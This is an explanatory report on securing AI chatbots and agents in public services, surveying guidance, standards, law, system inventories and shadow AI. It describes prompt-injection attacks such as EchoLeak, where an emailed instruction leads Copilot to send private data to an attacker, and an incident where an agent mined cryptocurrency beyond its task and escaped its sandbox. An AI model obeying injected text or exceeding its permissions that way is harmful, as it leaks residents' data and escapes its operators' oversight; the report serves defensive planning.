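# Assessing and managing the security risks of deployed AI systems in regional cyber resilience

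## What cyber resilience covers when public services use AI

Cyber resilience is the ability to keep essential services running through a cyber incident and to restore them afterwards. Councils, ministries and utilities have long planned for incidents that affect ordinary software. Many of them now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer residents' questions through chatbots, sort casework, forecast electricity demand and, in a few places, issue official documents. Attackers can manipulate AI systems in ways that do not work on ordinary software, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that a chatbot will process. Some AI systems have also done things that nobody asked them to do.

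The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that puts it to use. The developer, which builds the underlying model, is usually a different organisation, so a ministry may be accountable to the public for a service built on a model it did not develop. The ministry can seldom learn much by inspecting the model. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the opacity of most AI systems makes it harder to find the cause of an error or investigate an incident. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the warning.

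### Resilience and prevention

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "cyber resiliency" as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions. Unlike prevention, this approach assumes that a sophisticated attacker will sometimes get in however good the design is, and may stay unnoticed for a long time. Engineers who accept this decide in advance which functions have to survive, and they will sacrifice less important parts of a system to save them. Sometimes they can only hope to slow the intruder down until the essential work is done.

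A service manager may find an older definition in NIST's glossary easier to use. By that definition, a resilient system maintains its essential functions under stress, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", and recovers in a time that suits the organisation's work. If a council answers housing queries with a chatbot, resilience covers both preventing attackers from making it misbehave and what tenants do when the council has to switch it off. ANSSI and its partners recommend that organisations have a fallback way of operating without AI. They add that long and intensive use of AI could leave staff no longer able to take over the work when the system fails.

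Ross and colleagues note that resilience can apply to a single system, an organisation, a region or a nation. In this field, "region" can mean a group of countries that coordinate on cyber security, such as the European Union, whose NIS2 Directive requires organisations in critical sectors to assess their risks, take security measures and report incidents. It can also mean a state, province, county or similar area within one country, such as California. Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity* describes California's rules on cybersecurity audits and automated decisions.

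The reason to plan at either level is that public services share dependencies. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), gives the example of a breach at a company that feeds real-time data to an AI system, which could disrupt several public services at once. No single deployer would see the whole problem.

### One request through a deployed system

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website, is a convenient system to follow because its operators have published so much about it. The most detailed account is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, when the trial had at most 2,000 users. The Government Digital Service (2026), which builds the chatbot, has since opened it to all users of the GOV.UK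 app, after a quiet launch on 26 March 2026. Details of the software may have changed since the record was published, but the order of the steps is typical.

The system's central component is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces output by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text the model works from each time it runs.

A request starts when somebody types a question into the app, such as how to apply for a particular tax reference number. Anyone with the app can submit text, including hostile text. Ordinary code first checks the question for patterns typical of personal data, such as email addresses and 16-digit card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. The LLM then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that government guidance can answer, and picks a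 way of responding from a fixed set that the team wrote.

If guidance can answer the question, the system finds it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents at the time of a request and places them in the model's prompt. A smaller model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search index returns the passages whose numbers are closest. In October 2025 the index held about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. Anyone who can publish on GOV.UK can therefore get text into the model's prompt. That group is fairly restricted, whereas an assistant that searches a council's inbox can receive text from anyone who knows the address.

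The system now combines the team's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question into a prompt, and the LLM writes an answer. All three parts reach the model as text, and models cannot reliably tell a legitimate instruction from a malicious one buried in the material they process. NCSC-IE identifies this as the root of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. Other parties supply code and components at this step. Anthropic developed the LLM, Amazon provides the hosting and the smaller search model, and volunteers and companies around the world maintain the open-source software on which the application runs.

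Another LLM pass checks the draft answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it. The answer then appears with links to its source pages. The chatbot does not make decisions or take actions for its users.

According to *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, a person using Ukraine's Diia.AI can write "I need an income certificate" in the chat and receive the document in their account on the state's service portal. This makes Diia.AI an AI agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human intervention between steps. Each action is a tool call. In the usual design, the model produces a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software parses that text, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, where it influences the next step.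 The agent therefore depends on code from the tool's owner and on text from whoever wrote the records that the tool returns.

In *A global case study from Google*, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation describes a gateway that acts as a barrier between Diia.AI's users and the model. EGAP, the Swiss-supported programme behind the phone version, adds in *Diia.AI on smartphones* that personal data stays inside Diia's own secure perimeter. Both are the operators' accounts of their own system, which EGAP described as still in open beta testing.

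Permissions matter more when an AI system calls tools than when it only writes answers. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. A system fetching an income certificate, for example, would be able to request the document for the person who has signed in, but not search anyone else's tax records. NCSC-IE warns that agents often hold elevated credentials and connect to databases and operational tools, so a hijacked agent can access much more than its task requires.

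Even a carefully designed system carries residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are in place and that someone must accept or refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested whether GOV.UK Chat could be made to produce output outside its intended use, as did a separate IT health check. DSIT reports that both found the chatbot resilient overall, and that both cautioned that nobody can guarantee every such attempt will fail. For a chatbot that summarises public guidance, the residual risk is mostly a wrong or embarrassing answer, which a reasonable official might accept. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept in an agent that can make payments.

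### Three threats under one name

Public statements about "AI and cyber security" often fail to distinguish three problems that require different work: attackers who use AI, attacks on an organisation's own AI systems, and AI systems that exceed their instructions with no attacker present.

Attackers who use AI can threaten an organisation that has no AI of its own. ANSSI and its partners list phishing, scanning for vulnerabilities and writing malicious code among the techniques that AI already makes cheaper and easier to carry out at scale. They then set these attacks aside to deal with the security of AI systems themselves. This division is sensible because patching software promptly and having staff who recognise fraudulent emails help against AI-assisted attacks whether or not the organisation has a chatbot.

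Attackers can reach a deployer's own AI system through its prompts, training data, suppliers or servers. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, a planned companion to its general cybersecurity framework, treats such attacks as one of three overlapping areas, alongside AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence. (The project page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft has "AI".) None of the three obviously covers a system that misbehaves without an attacker. A separate section on agents, which NIST (2026) floated in a working paper for a May 2026 session, may close this gap. Its proposed topics include "goal hijack", which implies an attacker, and "unintended tool usage", which can happen without one.

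A 2025 incident is an example of the missing category. According to NCSC-IE's summary, the developers of the Agentic Learning Ecosystem reported that an agent had begun mining cryptocurrency, which was unrelated to its assigned work. The agent got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, through insecure connections, and was detected because of unusual network traffic. This happened in the developers' own test environment. The incident shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how often a council or a utility should expect it.

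This section covers both attacks on an organisation's own AI systems and AI systems that exceed their instructions. It treats them together because they can look identical while they are happening, and because tight permissions limit the harm in both cases. For example, if a log shows an agent sending a confidential file to an outside address, the cause may be a hidden instruction in a document or the model's own bad choice, and staff have to contain the damage before they know which. Ross and colleagues make a similar point about conventional intrusions, which skilled attackers can make look like human error or a structural failure.

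### What there is to lose

Security specialists usually sort harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Ross and colleagues give the standard US definitions. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or a system.

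EchoLeak, a vulnerability reported in 2025 in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, threatened confidentiality. An attacker could send a victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer an unrelated question, the instructions could make it send private information from earlier chats to the attacker's servers, even if the victim had not clicked on anything.

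NCSC-IE illustrates a loss of integrity with a hypothetical but plausible case at an electricity grid operator. A disgruntled employee alters historical consumption figures, which makes the AI system's forecasts wrong even though the model itself is unchanged. The distribution plan based on those forecasts leaves some areas short of power and overloads others. Data poisoning happens earlier in the process, when an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from so that it misbehaves later.

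A system that accepts unlimited requests puts its availability at risk. LLMs use a lot of computing power for each answer, so a flood of queries can slow or stop the service and run up a large bill.

The cryptocurrency miner does not fit neatly under any of the three, since it may not have disclosed, altered or interrupted anything. Resilience engineers use a broader definition of harm for this sort of reason. Ross and colleagues include the unauthorised use of resources, even when it disrupts nothing, as well as lost confidence in a system and failures that spread to other systems.

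### How a system becomes vulnerable after launch

An AI service can become vulnerable even if the deployer's code has not changed since its security review, whereas conventional software changes mostly when somebody installs an update.

The model behind a service may change. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its Tessa chatbot after a move to a generative AI system led to harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes the failure to too little testing and risk assessment around the update. A deployer can reduce the danger by keeping the service on a fixed model version, and DSIT's record identifies the version of Claude behind GOV.UK Chat by a dated label. This only postpones the problem, because developers eventually withdraw old versions. The record therefore also mentions constant monitoring for model changes that could affect the service.

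The data changes much more often. GOV.UK Chat's index updates whenever someone publishes or edits a page, so the material that can enter a prompt today differs from what testers saw last month. This risk is modest for a public website with professional editors, but it grows with the number of people who can write to the source, which is large for a shared drive or a mailbox.

When an AI system is connected to more services, its mistakes can do more kinds of damage. Diia.AI began with the income certificate, and *Diia.AI on mobile*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, announced traffic fine payments and residency certificates. Each addition brings a new permission and a new source of returned text, even if the software that passes messages to the model stays the same. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) mentions plans to experiment with agents and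 to extend the chatbot to new tools and content, which would take it beyond the answer-only design that its testers examined in 2025. A connected service can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Future of Privacy Forum observes that an agent's operating boundary includes the outside services and data it uses, and the owners of those services set their own release schedules.

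## Choosing the guidance and rules to work from

An AI service can become less secure after launch, so a deployer needs guidance that covers the service's whole life. National cyber agencies, standards bodies and volunteer groups have published such guidance since 2023. Much of it overlaps, and nearly all of it is voluntary. A public body can save effort by starting with the security framework its auditors already use, adding its own national agency's AI guidance, and turning to the European baseline standard, ETSI EN 304 223, for detailed requirements. It must also check which laws apply. Those already in force are mostly general, and the European Union (EU) has postponed the duty that deals most directly with AI security.

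### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which later documents draw on heavily. According to ANSSI, more than 20 international organisations collaborated on the guidelines. They cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

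The guidelines mainly address "providers", a term CISA and NCSC use broadly. Anyone who builds a system on a model hosted elsewhere is a provider, including a ministry that writes its own chatbot around a commercial LLM, but a ministry that buys a finished chatbot is a user. The agencies place most of the responsibility on providers because users usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess a component that somebody else made. Providers should therefore choose safe default settings and warn users about any risk they could not remove. The principle is sensible, but it leaves a council that has bought an AI product with few instructions to follow.

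The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) in January 2025 and planned to use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI (2025) published the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

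*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, traces the standard's origins in earlier guidance. These origins are easy to see in the text, where several principles, such as "Identify, track and protect the assets", nearly repeat headings from the 2023 guidelines, and the definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The largest additions are a separate phase for retiring a system and a finer division of responsibilities, which gives deployers duties of their own.

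### What the ETSI standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles in five phases. Secure design has four, on staff awareness, designing for security, managing threats and human responsibility. Secure development has five, on assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Secure deployment has one, on communication with users. Secure maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and secure end of life has one, on disposing of data and models.

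Each principle has numbered provisions, most of which name who has to act. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator, ETSI's term for a deployer, embeds the system in its own infrastructure or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls access to the data and looks after its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, the Government Digital Service would be both Developer and System Operator of GOV.UK Chat under these definitions, even though Anthropic made the underlying model.

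In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a provision's wording determines how much weight it has.

- **Permissions (5.1.2-6).** If an AI system will interact with other systems or data sources, inside or outside the organisation, Developers and System Operators shall give it only the permissions it needs to function. They shall also assess the risk of those permissions. This is least privilege applied to AI, and it would govern a system like Diia.AI that fetches documents from state registers.
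- **Poorly documented components (5.2.3-2).** A System Operator that chooses a model or component without good documentation or security shall be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier existed. It shall carry out a risk assessment, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users in an accessible form.
- **Logs (5.4.2-1 and 5.4.2-2).** System Operators shall log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. They should analyse those logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour.

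An operator could meet the standard's logging requirement by storing logs that nobody reads, even though unusual network traffic exposed the cryptocurrency-mining agent in 2025. Similarly, ETSI requires System Operators to test before deployment but only recommends independent testers. A deployer that uses the standard as a checklist would do well to treat the recommendations to review logs and use independent testers as requirements.

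Even full conformity leaves residual risk. ETSI allows System Operators to consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, and acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they choose. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

### Four national starting points

France, Singapore, Ireland and Malaysia have each issued guidance that a deployer could use before or instead of the ETSI standard. All four favour assessing risk first and building security in from the design stage. Their guidance differs more in its intended readers and in how much practical help it gives.

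The French document has the widest backing and the least detail. ANSSI and its partners recommend that an organisation first consider how sensitive the proposed use is, then choose a system whose complexity, security and openness to audit suit that use. They sort AI-specific attacks into three types. Poisoning alters training data or the model itself, extraction recovers confidential data from a system, and evasion alters inputs to change how the system behaves. An appendix has self-assessment questions, including some a technical team might not think to ask, such as whether a supplier is financially healthy and whether the contract lets the customer get its data out.

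The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) is written for the "system owner" and leaves fairness and transparency to other guidance. The practical controls are in a separate Companion Guide, so a manager can read the principles alone, but an engineer needs both documents.

Ireland's guidance is the most convenient for a small public body. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* condenses ETSI's 13 principles into seven and presents the controls as questions, for instance whether the organisation has tested a way to switch the system off safely. Readers should start with the agency's risk assessment, which describes the threats, and go to ETSI directly if they need formal conformity. (The Irish appendix misnumbers the standard as EN 104 223 and links to the April 2025 specification, so they should look up EN 304 223 themselves.)

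Two scenarios in the Irish guidelines show how the effort can vary with the risk. In one, a department of about 500 staff adopts a browser-based writing assistant that has no access to mailboxes or shared files. It writes an acceptable use policy, checks the vendor's security certificates, trains staff and runs a four-week pilot. Every month it checks that no update has reset the setting that keeps its data out of model training. In the other, a large department builds its own public chatbot and hosts the model. It separates the public part from internal systems, hires independent testers to attack the model and the infrastructure, and tests a kill switch for each tier.

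Neither scenario involves an AI agent, so an organisation planning to deploy one will find more in the Malaysian and Singaporean material. The *AI Systems Cyber Security Framework* from Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) is for public and private organisations and covers systems from development to retirement. NACSA's chief executive, Megat Zuhairy Megat Tajuddin, explained how it applies to agents in The Star's *Risk-based approach vital in ensuring digital safety* (2026). Each agent should have its own traceable identity, a named owner, minimal permissions that expire, continuous monitoring and a kill switch. He also wants explicit human approval for financial transfers, changes to payment recipients, password resets and changes to digital identity records, a list specific enough to copy into a procurement document.

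The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) announced an addendum on securing AI agents at its 2025 cyber week. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the addendum extends the risk assessment to an agent's level of autonomy, its capabilities and the points in its workflow where something could go wrong. Customers who rent an agent as an online service can use the results to raise specific security concerns with the vendor. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a web page dated 17 June 2026, still lists the addendum as out for public consultation, so a deployer should check the addendum's status before citing it in a contract.

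None of the four documents is binding. NCSC-IE adds that its guidelines are neither legal advice nor a form of risk acceptance, so a department cannot defend a bad decision by pointing to them. Before the Malaysian guidelines were launched, Cheam (2026) reported in *AI Security Guidelines Expected in July 2026* that they would serve only as a reference "for the time being". *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (The Star, 2026) describes a proposed Malaysian bill that would go further and regulate both developers and deployers.

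| Issuer | Date | Main audience | Legal force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and NCSC | Nov 2023 | Organisations that build AI systems | Advisory | The original four-stage framework |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 2024 | System owners | Advisory | Companion Guide of controls; addendum on agents |
| UK government | Jan 2025 | AI supply chain | Voluntary | The basis for the ETSI text |
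| ANSSI and partners | Feb 2025 | Users, operators, developers, policymakers | Advisory | Attack scenarios and self-assessment questions |
| ETSI | Dec 2025 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Voluntary unless a contract or law adopts it | Numbered requirements by role |
| NCSC-IE | 2026 | Irish public bodies | Advisory | Worked scenarios and links to existing audits |
| NACSA | 2026 | Public and private organisations | Reference only for now | Specific controls for agents |

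### Catalogues of attacks

The documents above tell an organisation to model the threats to its system, which means working out who might attack it, how, and with what effect. They mostly refer readers elsewhere for a list of possible attacks. NCSC-IE recommends two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications ranks the main risks in systems built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and also includes data poisoning, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) and unbounded consumption (a flood of resource-heavy requests that can stop a service). OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 covers risks that arise when a model can act, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal or an agent misusing a tool. A team responsible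 for a chatbot like GOV.UK Chat can work mainly from the LLM list, but a team responsible for an agent needs both. The lists are short enough to cover in a one-day workshop, but their rankings don't show how likely an attack is against a particular council.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It arranges attacks in a matrix, with the attacker's successive aims as columns and the techniques for achieving each one underneath. ATLAS is more useful for planning a test than for briefing a board, because a tester can follow a plausible route across the matrix, from gathering information about a system to stealing its data, and check whether the deployer would stop or notice each step.

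NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides common definitions. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two suppliers who claim to resist "poisoning" may mean different things, and a buyer can use the taxonomy's terms to ask which attacks each one means. NIST released a new edition in 2025, but ETSI's reference list still cites the 2023 edition.

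NIST's AI profile, a companion to its general Cybersecurity Framework, was still a draft in May 2026. Nemko Digital's *AI Cybersecurity Framework* lists the profile's three areas as "secure" (an organisation's own AI systems), "defend" (AI-enabled defence) and "thwart" (AI-enabled attacks). An organisation that already reports against the Cybersecurity Framework can use the draft to plan, but the draft's categories may change.

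### What the law requires

The AI Act contains the most AI-specific security duty in EU law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who is eligible for public benefits, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A chatbot that only explains published guidance would normally not be high-risk.

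The duty has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law of 27 July 2026 had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates.

Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, which the AI Act defines as the organisation that develops a system and puts it into service or on the market. A deployer's duties include following the provider's instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and keeping its logs. But a public body can become a provider without intending to. ETSI notes that a System Operator may count as a provider if it changes a system, so a ministry should take legal advice before adapting a high-risk product.

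Following EN 304 223 does not amount to compliance with the Act. Estonia's standards body adopted the text at the end of 2025, and the catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any directive or regulation. Two other European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing a separate cyber security specification for the AI Act, which NCSC-IE lists as upcoming. The two texts will probably overlap a good deal, so work on the ETSI baseline should still be useful, but a supplier's claim to meet EN 304 223 does not show compliance with Article 15.

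NIS2, the EU directive on security in critical sectors, applies whether or not a system uses AI. If an AI model helps to run an essential service, the operator has to manage the model's risks like those of any other system. The directive covers central government, and also regional authorities if disruption to their services could have a significant impact. Each member state decides whether to include local authorities, so similar town councils in neighbouring countries can have different legal duties. NCSC-IE notes that NIS2 also expands the responsibilities of management boards, which gives a security officer grounds for taking AI risks to the board.

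From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to design them securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A council that only buys such products does not have these duties, but it can require bidders to show how they will comply, including for AI features that it would otherwise have to take on trust.

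In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 still apply, and Parliament is debating a bill to expand them. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reported that the bill was at Report Stage in the House of Lords in September 2026, close to the end of its passage. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would add data centres, managed service providers, critical suppliers and "large load controllers" to the regime. A large load controller can remotely manage a substantial amount of electricity demand, for instance from a network of car chargers. Fines for serious breaches could reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Mondaq. Councils are not among the listed sectors, but they would probably see changes in their suppliers' contracts.

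The bill's treatment of AI is still unsettled. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and another 48 from Lord Holmes. Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute after AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. Lord Birt wants a single regulator because the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, but the government has so far rejected the idea. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled a further amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. British deployers can plan for wider scope and tougher enforcement, but the bill does not yet contain an AI-specific security duty for them to design for.

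### Ordinary security and separate AI standards

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning to business and government leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predict that frontier AI models will transform both attack and defence within months, and they list five actions: reduce the number of systems exposed to attack, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, strengthen identity and access controls, and prepare for incidents.

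The list is almost entirely a response to attackers who use AI. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies call for faster patching because AI shortens the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation. None of the actions mentions prompts, training data or model suppliers. Access controls and rehearsed incident plans would also limit the harm from a hijacked chatbot, but a council could complete all five actions without testing whether a hidden instruction in a document can mislead its assistant. The agencies describe the actions as "not new". An executive who asks for "the Five Eyes AI guidance" may therefore receive a sound general security plan instead of guidance on securing the organisation's own AI. The same agencies have published narrower joint guidance on AI data security, AI supply chains and agents.

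The statement reflects a view held by many agencies that AI security belongs inside ordinary cyber security. ANSSI argues that an AI system faces the same threats as any other information system, including through its hosting, and that existing good practice remains widely effective. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model. This approach is also practical, because a separate AI security programme would need its own inventory, risk register and meetings, and a small council may have one person to run all of them.

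The UK government justified a separate code of practice by arguing that AI differs from other software, citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. The strength of this argument depends on whether ordinary controls still work on a model. Some do, such as access control, but patching is a harder case. An engineer can usually fix a flaw in conventional software, whereas prompt injection has no comparable fix, so a team that treats it as a patching problem may wait indefinitely for one.

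Ireland's NCSC-IE tried to reconcile the two positions by mapping the ETSI provisions and its own seven principles onto CyFun, the general security framework it recommends to public bodies. Staff training, for example, fits existing CyFun categories, but the agency adds a question about whether staff complete AI training before they get access to AI tools. It concluded that general frameworks may need extra AI-specific controls to achieve their stated outcomes. This was a desk exercise by an agency that already favoured CyFun, and it did not measure whether either approach prevents incidents. The mapping does suggest that the broad categories of ordinary security can accommodate AI, but that the detailed checks under them need additions.

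The disagreement is smaller than it appears, since ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cyber security, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to strengthen both established controls and AI-specific practices. A deployer can keep one risk register and one audit, then use the ETSI provisions to find gaps in its existing checks, such as an inventory that omits system prompts or a change process that does not cover new model versions. It can also write the provisions it cares about into its supplier contracts, which would make those parts of the voluntary standard binding on suppliers well before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

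## Listing the AI systems in use and ranking their risks

An organisation can apply security guidance only to systems it knows it has. The work therefore starts with an inventory that lists every AI system in use and records enough about each to judge what could go wrong. The organisation can then rank the risks and decide which systems to fix, restrict or switch off. The inventory is hard to complete because staff adopt AI tools without asking and suppliers add AI features to software the organisation already owns. Ranking the risks is also hard, because nobody has good figures for how often attacks on public bodies' AI systems succeed.

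### What to record for each system

In its adoption guidelines, NCSC-IE asks public bodies to keep a record of datasets, models, prompts, connectors and versions of third-party software, with the origin, history and owner of each. It also asks for a manual for each system, covering its purpose, data sources, known limitations and design decisions. These records help an engineer trace a fault. A manager deciding at short notice whether to switch a system off also needs to know what the system has permission to do and how staff would work without it.

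The entries below belong to a fictional regional authority, which governs an area within one country and runs three AI systems.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public chatbot that answers questions from published pages | Assistant that reads residents' emails, opens case records and drafts replies for staff | Agent that approves refunds of overpaid charges |
| Owner | Head of the website | Head of housing | Head of revenues |
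| Whose text reaches the model | Anyone who asks a question; web editors | Anyone who knows the email address; staff who write case notes | Anyone who submits a claim; staff who keep payment records |
| What it can read | Published pages | The shared mailbox and every housing record | Claims, payment history and bank details |
| What it can change | Nothing | Draft replies only | Refund approvals, which trigger payments |
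| Supplier | A cloud company | The same cloud company | A software firm that uses the same company's model |
| Fallback | Website search and a phone line | Staff read the mailbox | Staff approve refunds by hand |

The AI inventory needs a row listing the people whose text reaches the model, because any of them could attempt prompt injection. Ordinary IT registers seldom include this. System B reads email from strangers and can open confidential records, so it is more worrying than System A, the chatbot, even though far more people use System A.

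The permissions rows should record what the system's account allows, which may be more than the team intended. Staff using System B need only the record of the resident who has written in, but the system's account can open every housing record, so the inventory should list access to all of them.

By comparing the entries, the authority can also see that all three systems depend on one company's model, which it would miss in three separate project files. If that model becomes unavailable, the authority will need all three fallbacks on the same day, and the same staff may have to run them.

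### Tools that nobody approved

Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. In March 2025, a worker at the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held the details of people who had applied to a scheme for flood-prone homes. It had more than 12,000 rows, and up to 3,000 people were affected, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. In its official notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the authority said a former contractor had used a tool it had not authorised. It had no evidence that the information had become public but could not rule that out. The authority later confirmed that 2,031 people were affected, according to Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals*.

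A list of the authority's sensitive datasets and the people who could export them would have been more useful here than a list of its approved AI systems. It would have drawn attention to a spreadsheet that a temporary worker could copy in full, whereas even a complete list of approved systems would not have included ChatGPT.

Estimates of how common shadow AI is vary widely. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reported that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft sells approved workplace assistants, so it has an interest in the finding, although the UK's NCSC has since repeated the figure. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, cites a report in which 27% of government professionals said they used unsanctioned tools. The two surveys covered different populations, and neither figure is a good estimate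 for a single council's staff.

A council that wants its own figure can start with technical searches. In one NCSC-IE worked example, a department runs a discovery tool across its cloud account and reviews the results every month to check whether staff have moved to the approved assistant or are using it alongside unapproved ones. Expense claims, browser extensions and sign-in records can reveal more. None of these methods will catch someone who photographs a letter with a personal phone and asks a chatbot to summarise it.

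The council therefore also has to ask people, and they have to feel safe answering. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), a blog post by an NCSC security researcher, advises organisations not to reprimand staff whose unapproved tools come to light, because a reprimand will lead their colleagues to hide theirs. It is more useful to ask what task the tool was for, so that the IT team can learn which approved service is missing.

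The NCSC returned to the subject on 7 September 2026, saying that organisations should aim to reduce shadow AI because they cannot block every tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Like NCSC-IE, it warned that an attacker who compromises an AI agent could gain the agent's access. An inventory team with little time should therefore look for unapproved agents before unapproved chatbots. An agent connected to someone's work account can keep reading and acting after that person stops work, whereas a chatbot leaks what staff paste into it.

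### AI features inside existing software

The NCSC defines shadow AI as any use of AI technology that an organisation's approved systems and processes do not capture, according to Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*. This broad definition would include a writing assistant that appears in a word processor after an update, even though no staff member looked for it.

In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reported that the Parliament's IT department had concluded it could not guarantee the safety of some functions, notably writing assistants. The decision was a precaution against exposing data to outside AI providers, and OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026)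 records no actual harm.

A feature of this kind can arrive without a purchase order or a security review, so nothing prompts anyone to add it to the inventory. The IT team has to look for these features itself, for instance by checking the administrator settings for new AI options after each major update. The team can also ask the supplier at contract renewal which features use AI, where they send data and whether they are on by default. The inventory should include features that the organisation has disabled, because a later update may turn them back on.

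### How Ireland assessed its public sector

A body with a reasonable inventory can compare it with the assets and threats in NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026). The agency published the assessment with the adoption guidelines on 30 June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026).

NCSC-IE worked in five phases. It reviewed existing standards, guidance and industry threat reports, then presented its planned approach to GovCORE, a group of public sector representatives, to check that it suited them. It then surveyed the group, interviewed representatives of a selection of public bodies, and analysed and wrote up the results.

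The assessment has six classes of asset, each with its own main threats:

| Asset class | Examples | Main threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Citizens' personal data, classified information, training data, logs | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model inversion, manipulation, theft |
| Identity and access management | User permissions, service accounts, authentication keys | Prompt injection, model extraction, excessive agency |
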